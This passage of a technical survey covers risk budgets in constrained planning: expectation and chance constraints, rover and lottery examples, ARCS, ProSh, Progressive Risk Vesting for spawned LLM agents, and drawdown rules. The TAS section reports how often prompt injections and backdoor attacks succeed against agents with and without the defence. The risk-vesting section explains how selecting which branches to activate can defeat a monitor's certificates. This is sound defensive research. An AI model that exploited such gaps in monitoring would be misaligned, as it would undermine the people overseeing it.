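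The limit of 0.125 applies to the average from the start. With the better-paid loop, that average would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the agent must take the loop that pays 10 dollars, even though the better-paid loop's own risk of 0.1 is below the limit. An agent that began at the point of choice, with the same options and limit, would take the loop that pays 20 dollars, so the first agent gives up half its income because of a loop it can no longer enter.

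Chong and colleagues reply that the two agents have different limits. The first loop accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the permitted 0.125. The remaining 0.025 is left for a branch with a probability of one half, so the agent in that branch may visit bad states at a rate of 0.05. In their terms, it has "spent" 0.075 on the way to the choice. They prove that the original policy is still best under this reduced limit.

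The reply fixes the mathematics, but this is an odd kind of spending, because the agent hasn't visited any bad states when it chooses. Chong and colleagues concede that the objection has force, and they cite a principle from research on risk-averse planning that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen.

Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run rate to stay within the limit with probability one. This is the almost-sure constraint applied to a rate instead of a total. In the example, no policy satisfies it, because with probability one half the agent gets stuck in a loop with a rate of 0.2. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. The calculation then excludes that loop, and the agent takes the loop that pays 20 dollars. The expected rate from the start is then 0.15, so this does not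 help an owner who needed 0.125.

### The lottery winner who may go broke

Haviv's agent has too little left after a lucky start. Chong and colleagues constructed an example in which a lucky agent has far too much. A person might win a lottery, and wants to limit the probability of going broke before retirement to 0.3. Chow and Pavone use these numbers, with a 10% chance of winning:

| Outcome and choice | Satisfaction | Probability of going broke |
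|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and spend | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose and save | 10 | 0.2 |

If the person saves after losing, that branch uses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of the limit. The remaining 0.12 goes to the winning branch, which has a probability of 0.1, so the winner has a balance of 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the winner faces no limit and may squander everything. The balance grows as winning becomes less likely, and with a 1% chance of winning it would be about 10.

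Chow and Pavone report that their method avoids this result, and that the best policy is to save in both cases, for an average satisfaction of 12. But their own equation also permits squandering after a win and saving after a loss, which has an average satisfaction of 14. The balances are then 1 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, and their average of 0.28 is within the limit.

Letting the agent choose at random changes the answer again. Spending after a loss adds 10 units of satisfaction for an extra 0.2 of risk, or 50 per unit of risk. Squandering after a win adds 20 for an extra 0.95, or about 21 per unit. An agent that applies a single price to risk would therefore use all of its spare risk after a loss, when it would spend about 64% of the time. It would save after a win, and its average satisfaction would be 17.75. So the winner squanders in this example only because Chow and Pavone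 exclude random choices, which leaves the spare risk with no better use. Allowing random choices doesn't remove the problem in general. If the limit were 0.4, the loser could always spend, and enough risk would remain for the winner to squander about 37% of the time.

Limiting other measures of risk can lead to worse behaviour than limiting the average. Chow and Pavone describe an agent with a limit on the variance of its total cost. It incurs a cost of either 0 or 10 in the first stage, with equal probability, and 10 in the second, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent switches to a policy that incurs 20 in the second stage whenever the first-stage cost was 0. The total is then always 20, so the agent reduces the variance to zero by giving up the chance of a lower total.

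### The rover that enters the rocky tunnel

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar problem in agents that can't observe everything around them. A rover must pass through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the expected damage to the rover must not exceed 5 units.

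If the sensor reports rocks, the probability of rocks in tunnel A rises to 0.8 and the expected damage is 8. If the sensor reports clear ground, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected damage is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always enters tunnel A has an expected damage of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which exactly meets the limit. The optimal policy is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. Half of the time, the rover therefore enters after a report of rocks, with an expected damage of 8, even though a safe tunnel is available.

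Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The name suits a lone rover better than a fleet. If an operator has many rovers and a common stock of spare wheels, low damage in some caves offsets high damage in others. A lone rover with broken wheels gains nothing from the lower damage that another rover would have taken in other caves.

The policy also causes trouble if the rover replans along the way. In a simplified version of the cave, always choosing A earns 12 and choosing B at the start earns 10, and both policies have an expected cost of 5. A rover that starts with the first policy but replans with a limit of 5 after the sensor reports rocks switches to B. In the experiments, a planner that kept replanning in this way earned only 6.12, less than it would have earned by choosing B at the start.

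### A bound at every history

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history of actions and observations, and not only at the start. The balance $d_t$ starts at the limit and falls by the expected cost of each action, $\bar{c}_t$, given what the agent knows at the time:

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - \bar{c}_t}{\gamma}, \qquad d_0 = B$$

At every step, the expected harm from then on must be at most $d_t$. The update has the same form as the one in Sauté RL, except that it deducts an action's expected harm instead of the harm that occurred. The agent therefore has the same balance whatever it observes after an action, and it can't exceed the limit after one observation because it would have expected less harm after another. The rover may enter tunnel A after a report of clear ground, when it expects 2 units of damage, but not after a report of rocks, when it expects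 8.

The agent no longer needs to randomize. If a policy mixes several actions after some history, each must satisfy the bound by itself, so the agent can always take the one with the highest reward. The best policy also remains the best when the agent replans, as long as it keeps the updated balance.

Some runs can still exceed the limit under the bound. A report of clear ground is wrong 20% of the time, so a rover that follows the rule still hits rocks in one cave in ten and takes 10 units of damage, twice the limit. The bound may also leave the agent with no permitted policy from the start, as Haviv's remedy does, if bad luck can put the agent in a position where even its safest option has an expected cost above the balance.

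Carrying a risk budget through the episode can also reduce the reward. Ho and colleagues compared their planner, ARCS, with CGCP, which applies the limit only at the start. They used RockSample, a standard task in which a rover collects valuable rocks, and the tiger task, in which the agent listens at two doors before opening one.

| Task | CGCP: reward | CGCP: runs that broke the bound | ARCS: reward |
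|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

ARCS never broke the bound. CGCP was not designed to satisfy it, so its violation rates show how often the two kinds of limit conflict, not that it failed at its own task. In the tunnels task, CGCP entered the rocky tunnel 51% of the time even after observing the rocks.

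The rewards of ARCS were more than a third lower in three of the six tasks, though Ho and colleagues describe them as competitive. The bound may not explain the whole shortfall. When they raised the limit to 1,000, high enough to have no effect, ARCS still earned only 14.9 on the medium RockSample task, while a planner without constraints earned 23.9 in the same time. ARCS searches separately for every combination of balance and belief about the world, which slows it down. It may also fail to finish on some problems.

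### A shield that works on averages

*ProSh*, presented in 2026 at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, applies the expected-cost budget to deep reinforcement learning, where the agent has no model of its environment. The agent keeps an overall balance and a separate balance for each action it might take. A "backup critic", a neural network trained alongside the agent, estimates the lowest expected cost that could follow each action, and no action may have a balance below that estimate.

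A shield then checks the agent's probabilities before it acts. Suppose the balance is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The agent wants to take a risky action, with an expected cost of 1, 80% of the time, and a harmless one otherwise. The average is 0.8, which is too high. The shield mixes this choice with the action that the critic considers safest, here the harmless one, until the average fits:

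$$(1-\lambda) \times 0.8 + \lambda \times 0 = 0.5$$

In this equation $\lambda$ is the weight on the safest action, not a price. It comes to 0.375, which lowers the probability of the risky action to 50%. The random draw then divides the budget, so the agent's balance becomes 1 if it draws the risky action and 0 if it draws the harmless one.

The agent has less control when the environment is random. After the action, the balance follows the same "soft" update that Brahmanage and Kumar use, so every possible next state gets equal slack. Chow and Pavone's equation would let the agent move slack to outcomes where it would earn more, but this update doesn't. That helps to explain why *ProSh* proves near-optimality only for deterministic environments. As a next step, *ProSh* proposes that the agent learn which outcomes make the best use of the budget.

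The safety guarantee also covers random environments. If the agent starts with a balance of $x_0$ that covers the estimated minimum cost, its expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The guarantee holds throughout training, but it can be loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest error of just 0.1, the second term is 20, while the limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. Early in training, when the critic knows little, the error could be much larger. The designer can start with a lower balance to compensate, but has to guess how much lower.

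The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with three training runs each. The cost stayed below the limit throughout training on two speed-limited running tasks, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. The two tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards were harder. Average costs were mostly within the limit, but on one of these tasks the variation between runs extended above it.

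A Lagrangian method, which learns the price during training, exceeded the limit on all six tasks. A second version that adjusts the price more steadily stayed within the limit on only one. This is a practical weakness of pricing harm, because the theory assumes the right price is known, while the agent has to act before it has found one. An algorithm based on Sauté RL was the safest overall. It earned very little reward on the two goal tasks but the most of any method on one of the running tasks, so its caution didn't always lead to low reward. Three runs per task are too few to say much about rare failures, and the results are averages, which are all that an expectation constraint limits.

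### Tasks that never end

A changing price also causes difficulties in theory. Each time the algorithm adjusts the price, the agent's reward changes and its earlier estimates go out of date. Yu and colleagues avoid this for tasks that run forever, where the limit applies to the long-run average. Their agent observes its accumulated violation $z$, the total by which it has exceeded the limit so far, and pays a penalty that depends on $z$ through a fixed function:

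$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \Lambda z^2 / (2W) & 0 < z \le W \\ \Lambda (z - W/2) & z > W \end{cases}$$

At each step, the agent's reward falls by any increase in $\Phi$ and rises by any decrease. The slope of $\Phi$ therefore acts as the price of harm. The price is zero while the agent is within its limit overall, then rises steadily as violations build up, to a maximum of $\Lambda$. The ideal penalty in Sauté RL is infinite, but here a maximum is useful because it keeps the rewards within a fixed range.

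Setting $\Lambda$ requires knowing a margin by which at least one policy can stay below the limit. If the margin is 0.1 per step, the right shadow price is at most 10, and Yu and colleagues set the maximum, $\Lambda$, at twice that, or 20. For a run of 10,000 steps, $W$ is 100. An agent with an accumulated violation of 50 is penalized 10 per unit of further harm, and one with a violation above 100 is penalized 20.

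Yu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, both the total violation and the reward lost while learning grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the agent runs a hundred times as long, the bound on its total violation is about ten times as large, so the bound on its average violation per step falls to about a tenth. Earlier methods either had weaker guarantees or needed calculations that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

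Good periods offset bad ones in the total. An agent with a surplus of 50 units can exceed its limit by 50 units before it incurs any penalty. That is reasonable for average power consumption or average delay, which Yu and colleagues give as an example, but not for harm that later good behaviour can't undo.

The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, where the agent knows the reward and cost of every action in advance and must learn only where its actions lead. The agent must also know how much the long-term value of the best policy varies between states. Yu and colleagues tested the method on a small artificial problem in ten runs of 32,000 steps, and it violated the limit less and lost less reward than the leading method that adjusts a price. Computation grows with the number of steps to the power of 2.5, so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much computation.

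## The view that the budget is a probability of failure, shared out over the episode

Some failures are all-or-nothing. An aircraft, for example, either stays out of a storm or flies into it. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, point out that a large enough disturbance could push a vehicle off any safe path, and that such disturbances usually have some small probability. A wider safety margin lowers the risk and lengthens the route, but the risk never reaches zero. An almost-sure constraint, which requires the probability of failure to be zero, would therefore rule out every flight.

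A planner can instead accept some risk and limit the total. In one example, passengers accept a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone, and the planner looks for the cheapest route within that limit. This is a chance constraint, and the permitted probability $\delta$ is the budget for the whole flight. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses the term "risk budget" for this probability. The budget limits how often failures happen but not how much damage each one does, so it works best when all failures are about equally bad.

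In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) plan for exploration vehicles that a single collision could destroy. They note that if failure ends the episode, a chance constraint is the same as an expectation constraint on the number of failures, because the agent can fail at most once.

Ayton and Williams still advise against replacing the limit with a penalty for failure, which has the same weakness here as it did for the purchasing agent's motor orders. In their example, a penalty below 125 favours the riskiest of three actions and a higher one favours the safest, so no penalty selects the middle action, which has the highest reward within the limit. Tossing a coin between the other two would do even better, but they want policies without randomness because mission planners can interpret and repeat them more easily.

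### Splitting the limit among the steps

Calculating the probability of at least one failure in a long episode is hard, because what happens at one step affects the next. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, avoids the problem. If $F_t$ is a failure at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left[F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_T\right] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{P}[F_t]$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of failures. It can't be smaller than the probability of at least one failure, because an episode that fails at two steps counts twice toward the expected number but only once toward the probability.

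A designer can give each step a share $\delta_t$ of the limit $\delta$. If the shares add up to no more than $\delta$, and the probability of failure at each step stays within its share, the probability of failure over the whole episode stays within $\delta$, even if the steps aren't independent.

This simple method can leave some of the allowed risk unused. Suppose the limit is 1% and ten steps each have a share of 0.1%. In the best case, no episode can fail at more than one step, and the true probability of failure is exactly 1%. If the steps are independent, it is about 0.995%. In the worst case, a single cause makes all ten steps fail together, so the true probability is only 0.1% and nine-tenths of the limit is unused. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are close to the best case, because hitting one obstacle usually rules out hitting another.

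### Why uneven shares do better

Ono and colleagues illustrate the choice of shares with a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner.

If the car's position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, each share of risk corresponds to a safety margin:

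$$m(\delta_t) = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_t)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 centimetres and the track has one corner and nine straights. Equal shares of 0.01% require a margin of 37 centimetres everywhere. If the corner has a share of 0.091% and each straight has 0.001%, the total is still 0.1%, but the margin is 31 centimetres at the corner and 43 on the straights. The driver gains six centimetres of room at the corner, which shortens the path, and loses about as much on each straight, which doesn't lengthen it.

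Ono and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to get around a randomly placed obstacle in ten steps, with a 1% limit on the probability of failure. They measured control effort and averaged the results over 100 placements.

| Method | Cost | Probability of failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.672 | 0.95% | 25 seconds |
| Equal shares | 0.726 | 0.02% | 0.4 seconds |
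| Sampling 100 random outcomes | 0.635 | 12.4% | 42 seconds |

With equal shares, the vehicle used only about 2% of the risk it was allowed, probably because it came near the obstacle at only a few steps, so the shares for the other steps went unused. Optimising the shares lowered the cost by 7% and took about 60 times as long. The sampling method had the lowest cost, but only because it broke the risk limit.

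The calculation depends on a linear model of the vehicle and normally distributed errors with a known spread. A language-model agent about to send an email has no such formula for converting a share of risk into a margin.

### The balance after a risky step

The planner above fixes every share before the vehicle moves. An agent that carries a balance can choose each share as it goes, but it needs to know how much of the budget remains after it takes a risk and nothing goes wrong.

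The answer comes from the execution risk, which is the probability of failing from a given point onwards. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived it for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves a version for self-driving cars by separating failure now from failure later:

$$\text{ER}(s) = r(s) + \big(1 - r(s)\big) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \text{ER}(s')$$

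The risk from state $s$ is the immediate risk $r$ plus the later risk, which matters only if the agent survives. Suppose the total must equal the limit $\delta$, and the agent has the same balance $\delta'$ in every state it might reach. Then $\delta = r + (1-r)\delta'$, so

$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - r}{1 - r}$$

With a limit of 0.05 and an immediate risk of 0.02, the balance after surviving is 0.03/0.98, or about 0.031. Simple subtraction gives 0.03.

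The difference arises because only episodes that survive the risky step can still fail. Out of 10,000 episodes, the limit permits 500 failures. The risky step causes 200, which leaves 300 for the 9,800 survivors, or 3.06% of them. With a balance of 3%, only 294 survivors could fail, six fewer than the limit permits.

Subtraction is therefore slightly too cautious but never unsafe, and for small limits the difference hardly matters. If each step has a 1% risk, both methods allow five steps under a limit of 5%. But under a limit of 50%, subtraction allows 50 steps and the exact formula allows 68.

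The exact formula also assumes that later risk estimates apply to episodes that haven't yet failed. If the purchasing agent deletes a table and nobody checks the backup, the agent doesn't know whether it has already failed. It can't estimate its later risks on the assumption that it hasn't, so subtraction is the safer choice.

A planner can also give the surviving branches unequal balances, as long as their probability-weighted average fits the budget. Chow and Pavone divide an expected cost this way, and the case of the lottery winner who may go broke arises again.

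*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses subtraction for self-driving vehicles. Each step subtracts both the risk of a collision at the next step and the risk of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.1%, and a lane change has a collision risk of 0.02% followed by a braking risk of 0.01%. Subtracting both leaves 0.07%. If no further plan fits within that, the vehicle brakes, and the risk of braking has already been subtracted. The jammed warehouse robot had no way out that fit its remaining budget because nobody had reserved any for its escape.

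In two simulated driving experiments, the method was safer and less cautious than the strongest alternatives, and Huang and colleagues also ran it on a real heavy truck. They count a stopped vehicle as safe, though, which is doubtful on a motorway. They proved that a planner that resets its risk limit each time it replans can exceed the intended total risk by a factor equal to the number of steps it looks ahead.

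### Charging for authority instead of activity

Language-model agents can create other agents, which makes the risk budget harder to track. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must repair a live service. The agent creates helpers to diagnose the fault and draft fixes, and those helpers create their own. Most of them work on a disposable copy of the code, but eventually one asks for permission to deploy its fix.

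Deducting from the risk budget for every new helper would discourage useful exploration, but giving every helper its parent's permissions would make each one another possible cause of disaster. Wang's method, Progressive Risk Vesting, separates exploration from authority. While a branch (one helper's line of work) stays in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent the harm in question, it uses computing time but none of the risk budget. The system deducts from the budget when the helper requests real authority, such as a password or permission to deploy.

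A program called the governor handles each request. It requires a certificate, an upper bound $a_i$ on the probability that activation $i$ causes a catastrophe. If $a_i$ fits within the remaining budget, the governor deducts it and authorises one action with fixed details. Otherwise it refuses the request or requires a narrower one. A refused request leaves the budget unchanged, but once a branch has had real authority, the deduction is not reversed, and a second attempt needs a new certificate and another deduction. A parent may pass part of its budget to its children but can't copy it. With 5%, it could give two children 2% each and keep 1%.

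The guarantee requires two conditions:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}\right] \le a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i a_i \le \delta$$

$H_i$ is the event that activation $i$ causes a catastrophe, and $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ is everything the governor could observe before approving it, including all the information used to select that branch. Averaging the first condition over all possible histories shows that the probability of $H_i$ is at most the average charge for activation $i$. By the union bound, the probability of any catastrophe is at most the sum of these averages, which is at most $\delta$ because the charges never total more than $\delta$ in any run. This holds even if the branches depend on one another and their number isn't known in advance.

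The condition on selection is hard to meet. Suppose half of all branches have no risk and half have a risk of $2r$. A monitor that assigns every branch a risk of $r$ is right on average. But a parent might send difficult or suspicious branches up for action more often than easy ones. If the parent activates only the dangerous half, each activation has a true risk of $2r$, twice the certified risk. With $r$ at 1% and a limit of 5%, the governor approves five activations. If they are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%.

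Selection can happen again at every level of delegation, so a monitor that performs well across all branches may still fail on the few that reach the governor. Wang says that the theorem assumes valid certificates and doesn't show how to learn them. A monitor's risk score doesn't count as a certificate by itself.

The case for charging branches at activation rather than at creation is stronger. Any plan that fits the budget with charges at creation also fits with the same charges at activation, because the activated branches are a subset of those created. Wang simulated 200,000 episodes in which a parent picks the best-looking of several candidates. With a limit of 5% and a charge of 1% per candidate, charging at creation restricted the parent to five candidates. With charges at activation, the best number was 14, and the result was 5.75% better after a deduction for computation. The simulation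 is synthetic and its rules guarantee the cap of five, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real agents.

### When acting agents create more acting agents

Wang also models what happens without a budget. Each agent with real authority has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and it creates an average of $R_A$ further agents with real authority. If the number created follows a Poisson distribution, the probability $h$ that nothing ever goes wrong satisfies

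$$h = (1-p)\, e^{R_A(h-1)}$$

The factor $1-p$ is the probability that the original agent does no harm, and the exponential is the probability that none of its descendants do harm. The table gives the probability of at least one catastrophe, $1-h$.

| Average number of acting children, $R_A$ | $p$ = 0.5% | $p$ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

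When the average $R_A$ is below one, the chain of authority dies out and the total risk is roughly $p/(1-R_A)$, so making each agent 500 times safer makes the whole run about 500 times safer. When the average is exactly one, the total risk is roughly $\sqrt{2p}$, and the same improvement reduces it only about 22 times. When the average is above one, the chain may continue forever, and if it does, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however small $p$ is. With an average of 1.4, the chance of an endless chain is 51.10%, and making the agents safer can't bring the total risk below that.

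These figures are also synthetic. Real runs end. Real agents often share a model or a tool, so their failures aren't independent. If a shared defect is present with probability 2% and always causes a catastrophe, the total risk is at least 2% even when the chain is short.

The budget stops the growth directly. With a limit of 5% and a charge of 0.5% for each activation, the governor approves at most ten activations, however many agents request one. To keep the average total charge within the limit without refusals, a designer should keep $R_A$ at or below 0.9, because the expected number of acting agents is then at most ten.

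### Checking the worst outcomes of the next step

Pan and colleagues designed Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS) for multi-step workflows, in which earlier steps affect the risk of later ones. It doesn't need certificates. Its budget is in units of cost, with a limit of 20, but TAS belongs in this section because it restricts what might happen at each step as well as what has happened.

TAS samples 200 possible outputs before each step and scores them with fixed rules and a smaller language model. The rules give a harmless read-only search a starting score of 0.4 and an irreversible action in the most dangerous class a starting score of 26.4, which is more than the whole budget. The tail score is a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of the sampled outputs' scores. Suppose 189 of the outputs score 0.5 and the other 11 score 12. The overall average is about 1.1, but the tail score is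 12, so TAS blocks the action if only 10 units of the budget remain.

If the tail score is below the remaining budget, TAS allows the step. If the two are equal, TAS allows the step and then ends the run. If the tail score is higher, TAS rejects the action and has the agent choose another. After three failed retries, TAS gives a safe standard response and stops. The budget falls by the score of the step taken, not by the tail score.

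Pan and colleagues tested TAS on three benchmarks. Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo include prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in the user's request (direct) or in material the agent reads (indirect). Agent-SafetyBench measures how safely agents behave. The figures are averages over four language models, except on AgentDojo.

| Test | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench: direct injections that succeeded | 76.9% | 45.2% |
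| Agent Security Bench: indirect injections that succeeded | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Agent Security Bench: backdoor attacks that succeeded | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| Agent Security Bench: tasks completed without an attack | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: safety score | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2: attacks that succeeded | 6.8% | 1.4% |

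Attacks succeeded much less often and the agents remained about as useful, but they used 2.34 times as much computation. Nearly half of the direct injections on Agent Security Bench still worked.

Scoring the tail seems to matter. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail score with an ordinary average, direct injections succeeded 78.9% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Removing the budget check raised the success rate to 85.5%, but that doesn't show the value of a shared budget, because no version kept the tail score and compared it with a fixed limit at each step. It is also puzzling that removing the weights within the worst 5% raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 40.4% to 67.5%, since those weights differ from one another by only about 5%.

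TAS also gives a weaker guarantee than a probability budget. If the average of the worst 5% of outcomes fits the balance, the chance of exceeding the balance at that step is at most about 5%. Over ten steps, the union bound limits the chance of exceeding it at least once only to about 50%. The true figure may be far lower, but the method doesn't fix a total in advance. The samples also come from the language model, so TAS can't account for an outcome that the model never generates.

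### When a test makes the agent worse off

An old objection to chance constraints is that they can make information harmful. A free test should never do harm, because a decision maker can normally ignore it. But Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, constructed a chance-constrained problem in which a test had negative value and perfect information had an even lower value.

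A purchasing agent can run into the same problem. Suppose it earns 1,000 dollars by buying lubricant from a cheap supplier or 400 dollars by buying from a reliable one. The cheap supplier's batch has a 4% chance of being contaminated, which would ruin the machines, and the agent must keep the probability of ruin below 5%. Without a test, buying the cheap batch is within the limit.

Now suppose a free test detects every contaminated batch. If it finds contamination, the probability of ruin from the cheap batch is 100%, so the agent must buy from the reliable supplier. Its average profit falls to 0.96 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 400 = 976 dollars. If the test detects only half of the contaminated batches and never gives a false alarm, the average is 988 dollars.

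| Test | Probability of ruin | Average profit | Average profit if ruin also costs 5,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1,000 | 800 |
| Detects half | 2% | 988 | 888 |
| Detects all | 0% | 976 | 976 |

A better test lowers the agent's measured profit even though the machines are safer, because the profit figure leaves out the damage and the agent gains nothing under the limit by reducing the probability of ruin below 5%.

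Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, disputed that this was a real dilemma. One way to avoid it is to apply the limit to the total probability before the test rather than to the probability after each result. The agent may then buy the cheap batch whatever the test finds, because its total probability of ruin is still 4%. Information no longer has negative value, but the agent knowingly buys contaminated lubricant, much as the rover entered the tunnel after its sensor reported rocks.

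Another way to avoid the problem is to include the damage in the objective, as in the last column of the table, which makes the tests worth 88 and 176 dollars. This resembles stochastic programming with recourse, in which the decision maker pays to put things right after a bad outcome. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared the two approaches and concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They argued that a chance-constrained problem can lose much of its practical usefulness even when it is mathematically equivalent to one with recourse. The debate continued for years, and in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau (1987) still found it difficult to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

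The objection applies to Progressive Risk Vesting because its certificates must reflect every test result the governor has seen. An untested batch has a 4% certificate, which fits within a 5% budget. After a positive test, the certificate is 100% and the governor refuses the purchase. That is the right decision, but an agent that cares only about profit would do better by skipping the test. A designer can avoid this by making the test compulsory, or by penalizing ruin in the agent's objective as well as limiting its probability.

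## The view that risk should shrink as losses approach a floor

Under the budgets described so far, an agent may take a large risk late in the episode as long as the remaining budget covers it. Investment managers often instead tie the amount at risk to how far they are from an unacceptable loss, so each loss reduces the amount they put at risk next.

Suppose an investor has 100 dollars and must not fall below a floor of 80. If the investor always keeps 40 dollars in a risky asset, each 10% fall loses 4 dollars, and five falls use up the whole 20 dollars above the floor. If the investor instead always keeps twice the amount above the floor in the asset, the starting position is again 40 dollars, but each 10% fall removes only a fifth of the amount above the floor. That amount is 6.55 dollars after five falls and 2.15 after ten, so the investor gets closer to the floor without reaching it.

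*The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (Nielsen, 2013) describes a coarser version at hedge funds. A trader might begin the month with a risk limit that allows a daily loss of more than 3% on about one day in twenty. Once the trader has lost 5% that month, the 3% threshold drops to 1%, and after a 10% loss the trader must hold no risk until the month ends. At a loss of about 25% for the year, the fund closes the trader's book and the trader loses the job.

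The main reason to shrink risk near the floor is that a trader who reaches the final stop gives up all future earnings, so a position that is sensible far from the stop can be reckless close to it. Reducing risk gradually also avoids a sudden switch from full freedom to none. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how many decisions are left, which Tomashevskiy's driving shield needs to divide up its balance.

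### A floor that follows the peak

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, studied an investor who refuses to lose more than a fixed percentage of the highest wealth reached so far. If $W_t$ is wealth and $m_t$ is its high-water mark, the constraint is

$$W_t \ge \lambda m_t, \qquad m_t = \max_{s \le t} W_s$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the investor accepts a drawdown of at most 20%. Grossman and Zhou showed that, for a standard family of preferences, the best policy is to hold a risky amount proportional to the surplus $W - \lambda m$. Nielsen gives the form for an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth:

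$$\text{risky share} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\lambda m}{W}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of wealth that the investor would hold in the risky asset without the limit. It equals the asset's expected return above the interest on cash, divided by the variance of its return. An asset with an excess return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20% has $\alpha = 0.08/0.2^2 = 2$, so an unconstrained investor would borrow to hold twice their wealth in it. Ignoring interest, with a high-water mark of 100 dollars, the limit changes the position as follows.

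| Wealth | Amount above the floor of 80 | Risky share | Risky amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 82 | 2 | 0.05 | 4 |

When wealth is at its peak, a one-dollar gain also raises the floor by 80 cents and so adds only 20 cents to the surplus, whereas a one-dollar loss reduces the surplus by a full dollar. The position in the first row of the table is 40 dollars. A 10% rise in the asset increases it to 41.60 dollars, but a 10% fall reduces it to 32. This is why Grossman and Zhou found that the expected risky investment falls when wealth is at its peak. They found that it rises close to the floor, where gains don't yet raise the peak.

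A drawdown limit forces an investor to cut risk near the floor, but the risk taken elsewhere depends on the investor's objective. *Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio* (Agarwal and Sircar, 2018) considers an investor under such a limit who cares only about final wealth as a fraction of its high-water mark. In the paper's constant-volatility model, that investor sells the risky asset as wealth approaches the peak, because a new record brings no benefit. The position is zero at the floor and grows just above it, so the investor takes the most risk somewhere between the floor and the peak.

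### A floor that stays where it is

Portfolio insurance is a group of strategies for keeping a portfolio above a floor. According to Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance*, the version in use in 1987 relied on option theory, and Fischer Black proposed a simpler one without options. Black and Jones, and Black and Perold, developed this constant-proportion version in the late 1980s. The investor chooses a fixed floor $F$ and a multiplier $k$, and holds

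$$\text{risky amount} = k\,(W - F)$$

The difference $W - F$ is the cushion. At or below the floor, the investor holds only safe bonds. Nielsen notes that this policy maximises growth for an investor with a fixed floor if the multiplier equals $\alpha$. With a multiplier of 2 and a floor of 80 dollars, the policy gives the same positions as Grossman and Zhou's rule while wealth falls from 100 dollars, but the two differ once the investor has made a profit.

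| Wealth | Risky amount with a floor at 80% of the peak | Risky amount with a fixed floor of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Rises to 150 | 60 | 140 |
| Falls back to 120 | 0 | 80 |

An investor with the moving floor stops investing at 120 dollars and keeps 20 dollars of the 50-dollar profit, while an investor with the fixed floor can lose the whole profit.

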